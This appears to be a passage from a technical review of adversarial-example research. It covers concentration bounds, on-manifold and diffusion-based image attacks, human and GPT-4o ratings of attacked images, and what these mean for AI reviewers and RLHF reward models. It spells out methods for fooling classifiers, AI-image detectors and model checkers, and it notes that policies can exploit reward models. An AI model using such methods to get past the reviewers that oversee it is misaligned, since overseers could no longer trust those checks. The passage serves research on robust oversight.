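Gilmer and colleagues ran the first test themselves, on handwritten digits. They looked for a set of errors that covered 1% of the images and was as far as possible from the rest, and found one at a mean distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a mean distance of 1.3. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had twice that error rate, but its errors were about 5.0 away. So on digits, developers can push errors further away without reducing the error rate, which did not happen with the 60 sphere networks.

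Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues extended the test to CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 limit in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). Their method searches for the error region that grows least when an attacker may shift every image. The region they found covered 14.22% of images and grew to 29.21% under attack. Madry and colleagues' network had a similar ordinary error rate, 12.70%, but failed on 52.96% of images under attack. The spread of the data can therefore account for little more than half of the network's failures under attack.

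With a better search, geometry explains even less of the networks' errors. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated that the CIFAR-10 data would permit a robust accuracy above 93%, compared with an earlier estimate of about 82%. The best networks so far reach about 75%. Both papers show only that a suitable region of errors exists. Neither includes a classifier that achieves the limit, and training one might be very hard.

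Real images probably escape the bound because each class fills so little of the available space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data of at least one class are packed into a volume that shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, and that one does exist if the classes are also well separated. Salvatore and colleagues' low estimate for natural photographs, about 10 to 20 dimensions per class, fits this explanation. At n = 20, the sphere formula would allow a 1% error rate with errors 0.52 away, five times as far as at n = 500, though this is only an illustration because photographs do not form a sphere.

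Other evidence suggests that some of the pattern still holds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers images covered in random noise, for which the cap theorem has an exact counterpart. This counterpart predicts the distance to the nearest error from a network's error rate on the noisy images. In one example the predicted distance was 0.081 and an attack found an error at 0.159; in another the figures were 0.246 and 0.189. The paper also attributes most of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to fewer errors in noise. However, noisy images are off the manifold, so these results do not establish that errors on ordinary photographs have the same effect.

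The most direct test of the effect of dimension is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on the same pictures at several resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Attacks became easier as resolution increased, even though the classes were so tightly packed that an existing impossibility bound, similar in spirit to the sphere theorem, gave no information. Against the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another.

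The larger images have 39 times as many values, so at a constant error rate the sphere formula predicts a 39-fold fall. The result agrees with the formula in direction but not in size. The attack could also leave the data manifold, so the result does not show that natural-looking errors get closer as images grow. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

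Salvatore and colleagues favour an explanation based on the network, specifically the dimension of the region it confidently accepts as a class. In a simplified model, they represent this region as an ellipsoid in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, the mean squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. Their evidence from real networks is correlational, so it doesn't establish the cause. If they are right, developers could make a model reviewer harder to exploit by training it to accept a narrower range of outputs, even before eliminating its ordinary mistakes.

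## Attacks on and off the manifold of real images

The spheres experiment relied on an exact formula for its data manifold, but nobody has one for handwriting or photographs. Stutz and colleagues therefore made a set of pictures whose manifold they knew exactly, and trained generators to approximate the manifold of real pictures. They then compared the errors they could find by changing pixels with those they could find among pictures the generators could produce.

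### A definition that protects the label

Take a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and an altered image x̃. Stutz and colleagues call x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example when

```
f(x̃) ≠ y   and   p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃)  for every other label y′
```

Here p(y | x̃) is the probability, under the true data distribution, that an image exactly like x̃ has the label y. This probability is meaningful only for images that the distribution can produce, which excludes an image covered in crafted noise. The second condition requires the original label to remain the most probable. If a search changes a handwritten 5 until most characters of that shape are 6s, a classifier that answers 6 has not made an error.

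This deals with the label changes that complicate norm-bounded tests. But nobody knows p for real images, so the team relied on its generators to keep the label fixed.

### Changing the code instead of the pixels

The team trained a separate generator for each class, using a design called a VAE-GAN. Its encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, the latent code, and its decoder draws an image from a code. A decoder trained only on 8s should draw an 8 whatever code it receives. The attack encodes a test image as z and then looks for a small change ζ to the code:

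```
maximise  L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)   subject to  |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every i
```

The search follows the gradient as a pixel attack does, but it adjusts the ten numbers, and the decoder redraws the image at each step. It stops at the first wrong answer or after 40 steps.

For comparison, the team ran the usual gradient attack on the pixels, with a limit of ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Both limits are 0.3, but a pixel change of that size alters the brightness of one dot, while a change of 0.3 in the code can alter the thickness of a whole character. Comparing the two success rates therefore doesn't establish which kind of error is more common.

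FONTS, the dataset with a known manifold, contains images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts. Because the team wrote the program, they could search directly through its true settings. The other three datasets contain real images. EMNIST has handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothes, and CelebA has photographs of celebrities, which the classifier had to sort into male and female. The generators drew convincing characters but poor faces, and most of the altered faces looked unrealistic.

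For each set, the team trained classifiers on different numbers of images, from 250 to 40,000. This changed the test error while keeping the network design and training method the same.

### Noise leaves the manifold at right angles

The team tested whether a pixel attack had left the manifold by looking for the image on the manifold closest to the attacked one. On FONTS, this was almost always the original image, so the distance back to the manifold was about equal to the size of the noise, and the attack had moved the image roughly perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, the team approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours and got a similar result.

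Stutz and colleagues explain this by noting that a well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on an ordinary image and on the natural images around it. If the loss is flat in every direction along the manifold, its gradient can only point away from the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient moves the image off the manifold.

The explanation is plausible, but the measurement gives it only weak support. When the team searched for the closest FONTS picture, it held the letter and typeface fixed, which left six settings free. Each image had 784 pixels but at most six directions along the manifold, and random noise would have less than 1% of its squared length in those directions. Almost any small change to the pixels would leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. The same is true of photographs if Salvatore and colleagues' low estimate of the dimension of the photographs' manifold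 is right. The experiment does establish that pixel attacks produce unnatural images, which is what matters for oversight.

### Which errors fall with test error

The latent attack could also fool classifiers, for example by removing the tail of an 8 in EMNIST or the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues found these errors "significantly harder to obtain" than errors from the pixel attack, and the latent attack usually had to change the image more in total.

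As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the latent attack both fell. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's images were less realistic. The success rate of the pixel attack barely changed, and with simple fully connected networks it stayed near 100% regardless of test error. Under adversarial training on pixel noise, however, pixel robustness and test error were clearly related.

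This is consistent with the lower ordinary accuracy of networks hardened against noise, because those comparisons involve different training methods. Stutz and colleagues suggest that such networks must learn the noise patterns as well as the task, which takes more data. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of an ordinary one.

### Training on natural-looking errors

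On-manifold adversarial training uses the same nested search as ordinary adversarial training, but the inner search changes the latent code:

```
minimise over θ:   Σᵢ  max over |ζ| ≤ η of  L(f_θ(dec(zᵢ + ζ)), yᵢ)
```

On FONTS this greatly reduced test error, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and shrank further on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were worse. It disappeared when the team used one generator for all classes. The search could then turn one letter into another while the training program kept the old label, and test error was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

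On-manifold attacks can sometimes be made without a generator. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the team searched for the shift, shear, scaling and rotation that most confused the classifier, then trained it on the transformed images. This restored the gain and worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

Later groups tried the method on harder images. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, used StyleGAN, a much stronger generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They replaced each photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could generate, so the manifold was known exactly. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 with a generator that takes the class as an input. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under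 each type of attack.

| Images and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN pictures, ordinary training | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| StyleGAN pictures, pixel training | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| StyleGAN pictures, latent training | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel training | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
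| CIFAR-10, latent training | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |

Each kind of training helped mainly against its own attack. Training on pixel noise gave a little protection against the latent attack, but training on the latent attack gave essentially none against pixel noise. Training on both kept most of both benefits. On the StyleGAN pictures, the model trained on both reached 77.96% accuracy without an attack, 37.86% under pixel noise and 20.53% under the latent attack.

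The effect on ordinary accuracy was less consistent. Latent training raised it by 3.4 points on the StyleGAN pictures, and a version with a weaker, single-step search raised it by 6. On CIFAR-10, latent training lowered accuracy by nearly 13 points. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their generated images are not close to the originals, so the network may have been learning from poor copies.

Some of the benefit may come from concentrating on difficult natural cases, even when nobody has searched for the worst one. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make new versions of only those training images that a classifier is slow to learn, 30–40% of the total. This improved generalization by up to 2.8%, on ImageNet as well as on smaller datasets.

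### Average accuracy and the worst nearby case

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", because the test set could have contained any image that causes an on-manifold error. They are right that each such error is a test error found by deliberate search, but the success rate of attacks need not match the test error rate. Test error measures how much of the manifold a classifier gets wrong, while an attack's success depends on how the wrong parts are spread out.

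Suppose the natural images form a line one metre long. A classifier gets one centimetre of the line wrong, and an attacker can move any image by up to five centimetres. If the errors form a single stretch, the attacker can reach them from about 10% of the correctly classified points. If the same centimetre is divided into 20 pieces spaced evenly along the line, the attacker can reach an error from every point. The test error is 1% in both cases. The network in the spheres experiment was like the second case, because its errors were too rare to find by sampling but easy to find with a search.

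Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found that high accuracy did not ensure robustness on an even easier task. Every coordinate of a point lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other, so one coordinate is enough to classify it. Yet until the training set became very large, even for networks with over 99% accuracy, a search from nearly every correctly classified point reached a point within the training distribution that the network misclassified.

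Their results also varied with the networks' random starting weights. In 20 dimensions, they found a network that resisted the search, with an attack success rate of about 14%. When they trained new networks on the same data from different starting weights, the success rate rose to 99%. All of these networks were more than 99% accurate, though differences in accuracy within the last 1% could still matter.

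Adding the errors to the training data did not help either. In 100 dimensions, the team retrained a network on 100,000 ordinary points plus 20,000 errors that the search had found, and the search still found an error every time. However, this was a single round of retraining, not full adversarial training.

On realistic images, the same paper's results fit Stutz and colleagues' view better. Madan and colleagues rendered about half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn from known ranges, and then searched for small camera movements that caused an error. Against ResNet18, a standard network, the search succeeded on 71% of correctly classified images, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera settings. Across seven networks, the success rate generally fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The search succeeded on 45% of correctly classified images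 for the most accurate network, which had 82% accuracy, and on 85% or 86% for the three networks with accuracies between 58% and 64%.

### When the remaining errors are excusable

The strongest support for the link comes from a task with exact labels and almost unlimited data. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 numbers and can recompute the label after any change, so nobody has to assume that a small change preserves it. The network trained on 66 million curves and classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

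A pixel attack too faint to spot easily reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The most effective of nine sizes of latent attack reduced it only to 94.8%. When the researchers doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, ordinary error fell from 1.25% to 0.41%, and error under the latent attack fell from 5.2% to 1.38%. Both rates fell by a factor of three to four, as we would expect if the claim about generalization is right.

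The natural-looking errors were also concentrated on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve's code would have to move before the right answer changed, using a second network to guide the search. Of the ordinary curves, 6% were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the curves the network misclassified without any attack. Errors from the latent attack fell between these two groups. Errors from the pixel attack occurred at all distances, including on curves with an obvious crossing.

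The 94.8% may make the network look somewhat better than it is. The latent search could cross the true boundary, and its larger changes often altered the right answer, so that the network's new answer was correct. A search designed to preserve the right answer might find more errors.

Defending against noise was possible on this task too. Adding random noise to the training images raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on hard curves. Kindermans and Staats doubt that this would work as well on photographs, where there are more dimensions, less data and less certain labels.

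### How far to trust a learned generator

One ordinary network kept 94.8% accuracy under a latent attack on images of curves, while another kept only 0.26% on StyleGAN pictures. The link between on-manifold robustness and generalization would predict part of this gap, because the second network already got a quarter of its test images wrong. It had also trained on about 69,000 images, compared with 66 million for the first.

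The generators may account for some of the rest. StyleGAN did not have a separate model for each class, so Lin and colleagues relied on small changes to the code to preserve the label, much as a pixel attack relies on small changes to the pixels. Some of the attacked pictures may no longer show the original object, but some must still be recognisable, since the network with latent training gave the original label for 27.53% of the pictures in its own attack.

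Separate generators for each class don't fully solve this. Kindermans and Staats point out that a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can look identical. A generator trained only on 7s may draw such a character, and if the attack treats everything from that generator as a 7, the answer 1 will count as an error, even if most characters of that shape are 1s. Separate manifolds also hide the boundary between the classes, where the hard cases are.

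A generator can also be unable to produce some natural images, and an attack that searches only its outputs will miss any errors on those images. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that such a search has no more dimensions than the latent code. Its method doubles the available dimensions by adding the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, but the results no longer lie strictly on the generator's manifold. The ten-number latent codes that Stutz and colleagues used were especially restrictive, which may be one reason they found on-manifold errors hard to obtain.

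The manifold remains difficult to approximate. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) still estimates it from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set, much as Stutz and colleagues did on EMNIST. The method assumes that ordinary distance between images is a good guide to distance along the manifold, at least over short ranges.

### A reviewer of AI-made images

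The work closest to oversight concerns detectors that decide whether a picture is real or AI-made. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, attacked such detectors using Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise and a text prompt into a picture. They kept the prompt and the generator fixed and adjusted the initial noise until the detector accepted the picture as real. Stable Diffusion made every picture, so the correct label was always "AI-made". For each of 1,000 prompts, they found several pictures that fooled the detector, often after only about ten steps of adjusting the noise.

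They then added 6,000 of these pictures to a detector's training data and tested it on images from eight generators, seven of which had not supplied its training images. Average accuracy rose from 79.19% to 94.63%, whereas training the same detector on pixel-noise attacks raised it to only 81.76% to 83.49%. The latent attack's success rate against the detector also fell from 75% to 25%, but this is weaker evidence of better judgement than the accuracy gain, because the detector had trained against the same attack.

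A detector based on a different network improved by about 4 points on average but lost 15 points on pictures from the generator it had trained on. When Zhou and colleagues tested their best detector on a varied collection of AI-made images from the internet, it caught only 34% of them, a false acceptance rate of 66%.

Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that a developer who hardens a model reviewer against noise should not expect it to judge ordinary work better. On CIFAR-10, pixel training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points, and the network still failed on more than nine in ten natural-looking attacks. A more promising way to reduce natural errors is to improve the reviewer's judgement on natural work, with more data, harder examples or a search for its worst mistakes. Developers can apply the same training idea to models that check written solutions. Even with better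 average accuracy, the reviewer may still make rare errors that a system trained to win its approval could find.

A human second opinion may also be less useful here. Most pixel noise doesn't fool people, but the curves that still fooled the network under the latent attack also looked ambiguous to the researchers, who did not test this with other people. If the same holds for programs or research reports, people will often also struggle to spot the natural-looking errors that a good model reviewer misses.

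## Semantic and unrestricted image attacks judged by people

Pixel limits and single-class generators let researchers assume what an attacked image shows without asking anyone. The alternative is to let attackers submit any image and have people label it. In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed such a contest, using pictures of birds and bicycles.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Under the proposed rules, a defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and weights and can submit any image. The defender loses if the model confidently answers "bicycle" for even one image that every human judge agrees shows a bird, or the reverse. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days.

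A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each defence also had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. It could abstain on every attack image. For a model reviewer, abstaining would mean passing the case to a person. The reviewer could escalate up to a fifth of ordinary work and anything that looked strange, but it would not be allowed to confidently approve something wrong.

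In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) set no limit on how far an attack image may differ from an original, because real attackers often face no such limit. An attacker in the contest could photograph a bird, render one in 3D software, combine several pictures or use a generative model. Human judges would decide each image's true label, which the distance limit had been meant to keep from changing.

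Tests that limit the attacker to a set distance from the original picture also miss other weaknesses. One of the organisers' undefended networks labelled 98.8% of clean pictures correctly, but only 49.5% after an attacker searched for the worst small shift and rotation. In both cases, the network could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the main contest. Two made small pixel changes, and the third shifted and rotated the image. According to the leaderboard kept by Brown and colleagues, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network in December 2019 that scored 100% against all three. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) designed the training method for norm-bounded noise and describe it in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*.

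In April 2020 the organisers announced that they were verifying this result and preparing to launch the main contest, according to a copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The main contest appears never to have opened. The code in Brown and colleagues' public repository last changed in September 2020.

The perfect warm-up score therefore does not answer the contest's main question. Brown and colleagues had expected some defences to work against the fixed attacks but not others, and attackers never got to try other attacks on this one. A later contest, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), also allowed large, visible changes, as long as they did not change how people interpreted the image.

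### How recolouring and diffusion attacks work

People can recognise most objects in unusual colours, and colour attacks exploit classifiers that cannot. The simplest is Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift (SemAdv), which changes only hue and saturation. It preserves outlines and shading, but pixel values can change by far more than the usual limits allow.

Newer colour attacks treat parts of a picture differently, because a wall can plausibly be almost any colour but a face or the sky cannot. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the picture into regions and recolours each using colours recorded in photographs of real scenes. Another attack, cAdv, gives colour hints to a model that colours images, and alters the hints so that the classifier makes a mistake.

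Diffusion models create a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. An attacker can adjust the starting noise, as Zhou and colleagues did to fool detectors of AI-made images. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on an existing photograph. The attacker runs the process backwards to find noise that would recreate the photograph, searches for a change to that noise that fools a classifier, then runs the process forwards again.

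An attacker can also steer the picture while it forms. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, first take an ordinary denoising step towards a picture of the true class, which gives x̄. They then adjust it:

```
x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇ log p(wrong label | x̄)
```

Here p is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the wrong label, σ² is the amount of noise at that step, and s sets the strength of the extra term. Denoising keeps moving the picture towards a realistic image, while the extra term moves it towards one the classifier mislabels.

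These two aims conflict. When Jiang and colleagues optimised both together, giving more weight to similarity with the original lowered the attack's success rate. With less weight, the search could succeed more often by spoiling the picture. Huang and Tang likewise found that a stronger push fooled the classifier more often but eventually degraded the image.

### 346 people and six attacks

Papers on unrestricted attacks often describe their images as natural or imperceptible, and many support this with automated quality scores alone. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had people check such claims. They ran six attacks on 2,966 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Each photograph showed exactly one ImageNet object and had no obvious editing. The target was a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained against pixel noise of up to 4/255.

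The three colour attacks were SemAdv, cAdv and NCF. The other three used diffusion models. DiffAttack changes the latent code while trying to preserve the picture's structure, and ACA searches along a low-dimensional surface within the latent space. AdvPP samples pictures that are likely to fool the classifier and close in meaning to the original.

The team recruited 346 people online. Each person rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from a single attack, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Before starting, participants had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The team excluded anyone who failed two or more of the six attention checks.

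| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

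Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if its mean rating was within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs. Their statistical test assumed a larger difference unless there was strong evidence against it, because failing to find a difference would not show that none exists. All six attacks failed this test. Even AdvPP had a gap more than five times the permitted size, and it fooled the network on only about one photograph in twelve.

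The claim that such attacks look natural is therefore weak, at least when they target a hardened network. NCF is meant to choose realistic colours, but it often covered whole pictures in implausible ones. DiffAttack left some textures unnaturally smooth and damaged written text. The published samples looked better than those of Fazlija and colleagues, who mention as one possible reason that papers may have shown their most convincing examples.

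They conclude that success against the network did not correlate with imperceptibility. Across the six attacks in the table, however, the rank correlation between success rate and the size of the gap is about 0.7, so the more successful attacks tended to be easier to spot. Six attacks are too few to establish this as a general rule.

The harder attacks also made people less sure about real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA groups, real photographs scored 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 or more in the other groups, and sessions took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Convincing fakes can therefore slow a human reviewer down and make good work look suspect, even when the reviewer catches most of the fakes.

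The study probably overstates how well people would spot edited images in routine work. Participants knew they were looking for edits and had just practised finding them, and half the images they saw were edited. Someone checking thousands of mostly genuine images would have less reason to look closely. The mean ratings also don't show how many images passed as real, so they can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

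### Altered but still recognisable

Fazlija and colleagues set three conditions for an unrestricted adversarial example. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different one, and people must find it about as real as an untouched image. Brown and colleagues' contest does not have the third condition, so a bird with bright purple feathers would count there if all the judges recognised a bird.

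A picture can meet the first condition and fail the third. In one example from the study, NCF gave a photograph of a green lizard unrealistic red colouring. People can still easily recognise the lizard, but they can also see that someone has altered the picture. An image that looks altered can still be a useful test of the classifier, but it is a poor example of a plausible-looking failure.

The participants judged only whether images looked real and did not name the objects, so the study did not directly check the first condition. This matters little for recolouring, which leaves shapes intact, but more for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. In some of ACA's successes, people may not recognise the original object either.

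Automated quality scores are a poor substitute for either judgement. When the team combined eight of them, NCF ranked first, although people found it the easiest to spot. The number of images may partly explain this, because one of the scores, the Fréchet distance, tends to look worse for small sets, and AdvPP produced only about 240 images to NCF's 2,700 or so. Scores for individual images avoid this problem but did little better. Even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

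### GPT-4o as a screen

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, rate each picture separately on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, whereas a study with people cost about $293 per attack.

GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively, so it raised few false alarms. The table shows how often it rated attacked images negatively. The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of its images that GPT-4o failed to flag.

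| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Flagged by GPT-4o | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 88.7% | 5.1% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 61.4% | 16.5% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 90.2% | 3.0% |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 89.1% | 1.5% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 29.5% | 5.7% |

This low-effort screen would have reduced NCF from by far the most effective attack to one of the weaker ones. ACA would have become the most effective, with a moderate success rate and moderately convincing images. A developer who ranked threats by attack success alone would have prepared for NCF instead of ACA. However, ACA's success rate may be too high if some of its images no longer show the original object.

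The screen performed worst on the images that people found most convincing. It missed 70.5% of AdvPP's images and gave them a mean rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. This supports the claim, for both people and GPT-4o, that reviewers accept natural-looking failures more often than strange ones. The ResNet-50 instead failed most often on the images that looked least natural.

These figures come from attackers who were not trying to fool GPT-4o. An attacker who could query both models could search for images that passed both, and the last column would be too low. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o.

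### What hardening against noise bought

We can see what adversarial training achieved by comparing Fazlija and colleagues' results with those of attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. Four of the figures for the ordinary network come from Jiang and colleagues, and the DiffAttack figure comes from Huang and Tang.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 hardened against noise |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 88.0% | 14.2% |
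| cAdv | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| ACA | 88.3% | 42.8% |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| NCF | 91.4% | 92.2% |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different images and settings. Jiang and colleagues also count every misclassified image as a success, including the 7% that the ordinary network gets wrong without an attack. But four of the five differences are too large for this alone to explain. Training against small noise seems to have substantially protected against several attacks that ignore the noise limit.

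Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used their strongest attack to make images on an undefended network, then tested those images on 12 defended systems. The images fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer 42.1% of the time and each of the others 71% to 76% of the time. Several of the others had also had some form of adversarial training, so the kind of training matters.

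The NCF result shows that this protection has limits. One plausible reason is that hardening helps less as changes to the image get larger. Based on the image-quality figures in Huang and Tang's comparison, NCF changed a typical pixel value by about 45/255, compared with about 16/255 for cAdv and 11/255 for DiffAttack. All three exceed the 4/255 that the hardened network trained on, but NCF exceeds it by much more.

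Hardening may also have made the successful attacks easier for people to see. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network forces attackers to make more noticeable changes, though they did not collect ratings for the same attacks on an ordinary network. If they are right, a person and a hardened classifier would complement each other well against these attacks. With noise inside the 8/255 limit, however, some of the images that still fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network also fooled people.

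### Searching over ordinary edits

A "natural adversarial example" is a realistic image that a classifier gets wrong. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches for such images by giving an image editor ordinary instructions, such as a request to change the weather. Its method, Adversarial Scenario Attack, needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

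1. Gemma 4, a model that reads text and images, looks at a photograph and proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour of a surface.
2. FLUX.2, an image editor, carries out each instruction.
3. The classifier scores each result. The attack subtracts the confidence in the correct class from the highest confidence in any wrong class, so a score above zero means a mistake.
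4. The attack combines the most promising instructions and keeps each addition that raises the score.
5. Gemma proposes more specific versions of the best edit and avoids features of the less successful ones.

The attack may query the classifier at most 100 times per photograph. When an edited image fools the classifier, Gemma compares it with the original to check that the main object is still there and that the edit looks plausible. If Gemma rejects the image, its explanation feeds into the next round of proposals.

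Song, Go and Jung tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight classifiers. They counted a misclassification as a failure if the instruction explicitly mentioned the class the classifier chose.

| Classifier | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 |
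| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 |

The best earlier query-based attack reached 82.6% on ResNet-50 and between 21% and 53% on the other seven networks. Most of those earlier attacks had to stay within a distance limit, so part of the improvement comes from greater freedom to edit. The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool, but they are older designs with an early form of adversarial training, so their results don't show how the hardened ResNet-50 in Fazlija and colleagues' study would have performed.

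Images made to fool Swin also fooled ten other networks, at rates between 37% and 62%. Song, Go and Jung also took instructions that had worked on one photograph and applied them unchanged to 50 new photographs of the same class, across 430 classes. The classifiers got between 31% and 58% of the edited photographs wrong, depending on the networks involved. That count seems to include photographs they would have misclassified without the edits, so the effect of the edits is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

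In the spheres experiment, natural-looking errors were so rare that random testing missed them. A change of weather or background that repeatedly causes mistakes on new photographs suggests much larger regions of error, which a classifier could encounter without an attacker. However, the search selected the most harmful edits, so the result does not show how often ordinary changes of scene cause errors.

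### Who checked that the edits were natural?

The study used no human raters. The evidence that the edited images look natural comes from Gemma's check and automated scores, and Fazlija and colleagues found that both can differ greatly from people's ratings. People had found NCF's images the most obviously altered, yet NCF did better than Adversarial Scenario Attack on one of the scores that Song, Go and Jung report, similarity to the original (about 0.95 compared with 0.78 to 0.80).

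Gemma's objections also guide the next proposals, so the search can continue until Gemma approves an image. Some approved images will be good edits, but Gemma may have approved others by mistake. The 78% to 98% success rates therefore show that the method can get past a classifier and a model reviewer together, but not how often a person would find the result natural or even recognise the original object in it.

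A study could settle this fairly cheaply by asking people what each image shows and whether it looks edited. The first question would show how many of the classifier's answers were really wrong, and the second how many of those errors were plausible-looking failures.

### When a person would catch the error

For most of these attacks, a person who looked at the image would catch the classifier's mistake. They would only need to recognise what the image shows, not notice any editing, so they would also catch mistakes on genuine photographs that happen to confuse the classifier. A second classifier is a weaker check, since around half of the images that Song, Go and Jung made to fool one network also fooled others.

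People can catch these errors only if they are shown the images. A system that escalates only uncertain cases would miss the images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. A model such as GPT-4o could select images for a person to check. It would flag nearly all of NCF's images but fewer than a third of AdvPP's, along with about 4% of genuine photographs. To catch the remaining attack images, people would also have to check some of the images that neither the classifier nor GPT-4o had flagged.

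Asking people only whether a picture looks suspicious is less reliable than asking what it shows. Many people apply filters to their photographs, so an edited picture can be harmless, and an unedited picture can still get the wrong label. What a picture shows is also easier to judge than whether it looks suspicious. With a program or a research report, a reviewer may notice strange formatting at once but need hours to establish whether the result is correct. A reviewer short of time will be tempted to rely on how the work looks, and is then most likely to miss errors that look natural.

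## Optimising a model against a learned reward

Training a language model against a reviewer involves much the same search as the image attacks, although the developer, unlike the attacker, wants the reviewer to be right. In RLHF, the reviewer is a reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then adjusts a second model, called the policy, to make high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they deserve their scores.

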